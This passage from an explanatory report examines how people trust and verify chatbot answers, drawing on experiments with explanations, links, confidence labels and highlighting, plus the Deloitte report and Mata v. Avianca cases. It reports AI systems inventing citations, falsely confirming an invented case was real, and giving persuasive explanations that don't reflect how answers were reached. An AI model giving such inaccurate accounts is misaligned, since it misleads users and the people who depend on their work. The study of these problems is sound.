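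| Added to Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped slightly in both cases. Someone who copied Theta every time would have scored 50%, and the 52.6% scored with links is close enough to that for the difference to be due to chance.

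When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those answers were wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who had links but didn't open them answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Some of this difference may exist because the people who opened links were more careful to begin with. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so participants' intuitions often favoured the wrong answer, and links may help more with ordinary questions.

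The best combination depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score 74.2% with explanations and links, and 69.2% with links alone. Links alone would do better only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. But adding explanations would also lead people to accept more of the chatbot's errors.

Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, and 16.7% when it was consistent. One of Theta's responses, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were contradictory, and the questions they accompanied may have been easier. But a small 2023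 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, as described by Kim and colleagues, also found that explanations led people to accept wrong answers and that contradictions reduced the effect.

Some readers also mistake an explanation for a record of how the system reached its answer. At least nine of the 16 participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study made this mistake, some because the response had sources and others because it had numbered steps. One participant who knew more about language models objected that developers had trained ChatGPT "to provide answers that look like an explanation". The experiments on hints and mental arithmetic described earlier support his objection.

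### Explanations that a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify, and that explanations often fail because they don't. The paper's standard is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, the person has to accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which requires some way to tell them apart in each case.

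Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a route from the entrance to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a route.

Most explanations in earlier research list the features that influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending, but a wrong prediction can have a plausible list too. In another example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But it later calls the film terrible, so a reader would have to read the whole review to catch the mistake.

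Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | Unclear | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people achieved complementary performance with the explanation, but they also did so with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. All five successes involved mazes or answering questions, tasks that may suit teamwork for other reasons.

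Their argument is open to several objections:

- **Explanations should be faithful.** A made-up account of the AI's reasoning seems deceptive even if it helps someone check the answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn an AI's strengths over time and help developers find faults. For a single decision, they consider verification more important.
- **The standard is too high.** If an AI is much more accurate than its users, an explanation that persuades them to follow it will make them more accurate too. They agree, but ask what the human then contributes.
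- **Verification may work in only one direction.** A drawn route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may exist. Likewise, a citation that doesn't support a claim doesn't prove the claim false.
- **The reader may verify against the wrong thing.** A quoted passage is enough to confirm where Einstein was born if the source is trustworthy. A passage from the April Fool's article on microscopic bees would appear to confirm a false claim just as easily.

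The last two objections limit what a successful check establishes, but they don't undermine the central argument. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with it. They found that explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, while links, which gave people something to verify, made them less likely to accept its errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed for a task, with accuracy similar to ordinary search when the model was correct. Nobody can check everything, and users who try to check every detail may lose the time they saved.

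A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an answer about a tax deduction has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would find 80% of such errors, and a mistake would cost the user $500:

0.05 × 0.80 × $500 = $20

If her time is worth $60 an hour, she should be willing to spend up to 20 minutes on the check. Changing one number at a time shows what can make people check too little or too much:

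| Change | Value of the check |
|---|---|
| None | $20 |
| She thinks the chance of an error is only 1% | $4 |
| The check finds only 13% of errors | $3.25 |
| The check would also reject 10% of correct answers, at a cost of $30 each | $17.15 |

A fluent answer with several links can make a reader expect fewer errors, so she may skip a worthwhile check. Kim and colleagues observed a gain in accuracy of roughly 13% when people opened a link to check a wrong answer. This figure is only an illustration, because the questions were unusually hard and people chose whether to click.

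A warning is useful if it separates likely errors from unlikely ones. In the earlier example of an automatic checker, 57% of the flagged claims were wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. With the same loss and the same chance of finding an error, checking a flagged claim would be worth $228, and checking any other claim would be worth $10.

The calculation may also explain some of the low rates of checking in experiments. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75, so participants apparently lost no money for a wrong answer, while opening links took time. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of people said that an important subject prompts them to double-check.

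Leaving an AI's answer unchecked can be a reasonable decision even when the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish judging a person's reliance on an AI by the outcome from judging it by what she could expect beforehand. If the tax check cost $50, skipping it would have been reasonable even if the answer turned out to be wrong.

### Professionals who did not check

That defence rarely applies to references in professional work, where checking takes little effort and errors have serious consequences. If 5% of a report's 40 references were invented, two would be fake, and looking up all 40 at two minutes each would take 80 minutes.

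In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to an Australian government department. The report, which had cost about A$440,000, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI system.

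In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had already said that they couldn't find several of the decisions. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, stated under oath that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. This check had almost no chance of finding the error because it relied on the same system that had invented the case.

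These cases show that a check can go unused even when it takes little effort and the stakes are high. They don't show how often this happens, since nobody counts the reports and filings in which someone caught the error in time. One likely cause is that the person who saves time by not checking often doesn't bear the loss. A consultant may save an hour by not checking a report that the client then bases a policy on. Refunds and fines shift some of that loss back, but only after someone else has found the mistake.

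### Designs that make checking easier

Designers can make claims easier to check by placing the evidence next to them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them several designs. The users preferred quoted excerpts to bare links and wanted to open them inside the chat. One liked such a design because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when evidence appeared in the interface, for example under a dropdown button. Their own large experiment didn't include quoted excerpts, so it can't show whether excerpts lead to better decisions.

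That experiment tested confidence labels, percentages and source icons on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The labels and percentages showed either high or low confidence, such as 85% or 30%. The indicators slightly affected people's first impressions, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In everyday use, nobody reveals the correct answer, so people may act on that first impression. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

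A confidence label can also reassure people for the wrong reason. Some interviewees read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the text that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Highlighting doubtful passages has had mixed results. Li and Aral marked text in orange where the model had low certainty, and in one version also marked high-certainty text in green. Both versions lowered trust. People clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so the warning seems to have led them to dismiss the text rather than investigate it. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. In another study they cite,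 colouring text by its factuality made answers easier to validate and raised trust.

Li and Aral also tested Google's general explanation that its AI search uses high-quality web results to reduce errors. The explanation had no effect on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. This reassurance is false because a general description doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

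Another approach is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Fok and Weld explain that people who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it. This kind of prompt, known as cognitive forcing, can make people think harder about the individual case, but it takes more time and effort and may annoy them. An AI can also present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

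A search button is the simplest aid, but people have to be willing to use it. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a basic search page without AI summaries, and participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then switched the button to Google's web results without the AI summary. An ordinary Google search may show an AI summary, and a reader who stops there has only compared one AI answer with another.

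The table compares the designs on the three outcomes:

| Design | Trust | Checking | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Rises, even if they are invalid | More clicks and more time than without links | People accept 68% of wrong answers instead of 78% |
| Quoted passages | Users say they prefer them | More engagement with sources in an earlier study | No figure from these experiments |
| Highlighted doubts | Falls in one experiment, rises in another | Fewer clicks and less time | Fewer wrong answers accepted, more correct ones rejected |
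| Confidence labels | Small effect at first | Not measured | Not measured |
| Deciding first | No figure | Meant to increase it | No figure; decisions take longer |

The figures on how links affect trust and clicks come from Li and Aral, and the other figures for links come from the responses without explanations in Kim and colleagues' study. Links have the best evidence so far, although their effect on decisions is modest. Quoted passages are the most promising next step because they make the same check quicker. For example, a reader who saw the 27% in the summary of Illingworth and Jack's article could notice in seconds that the quoted passage didn't contain the figure, provided the system quoted the source accurately and she read the quotation.
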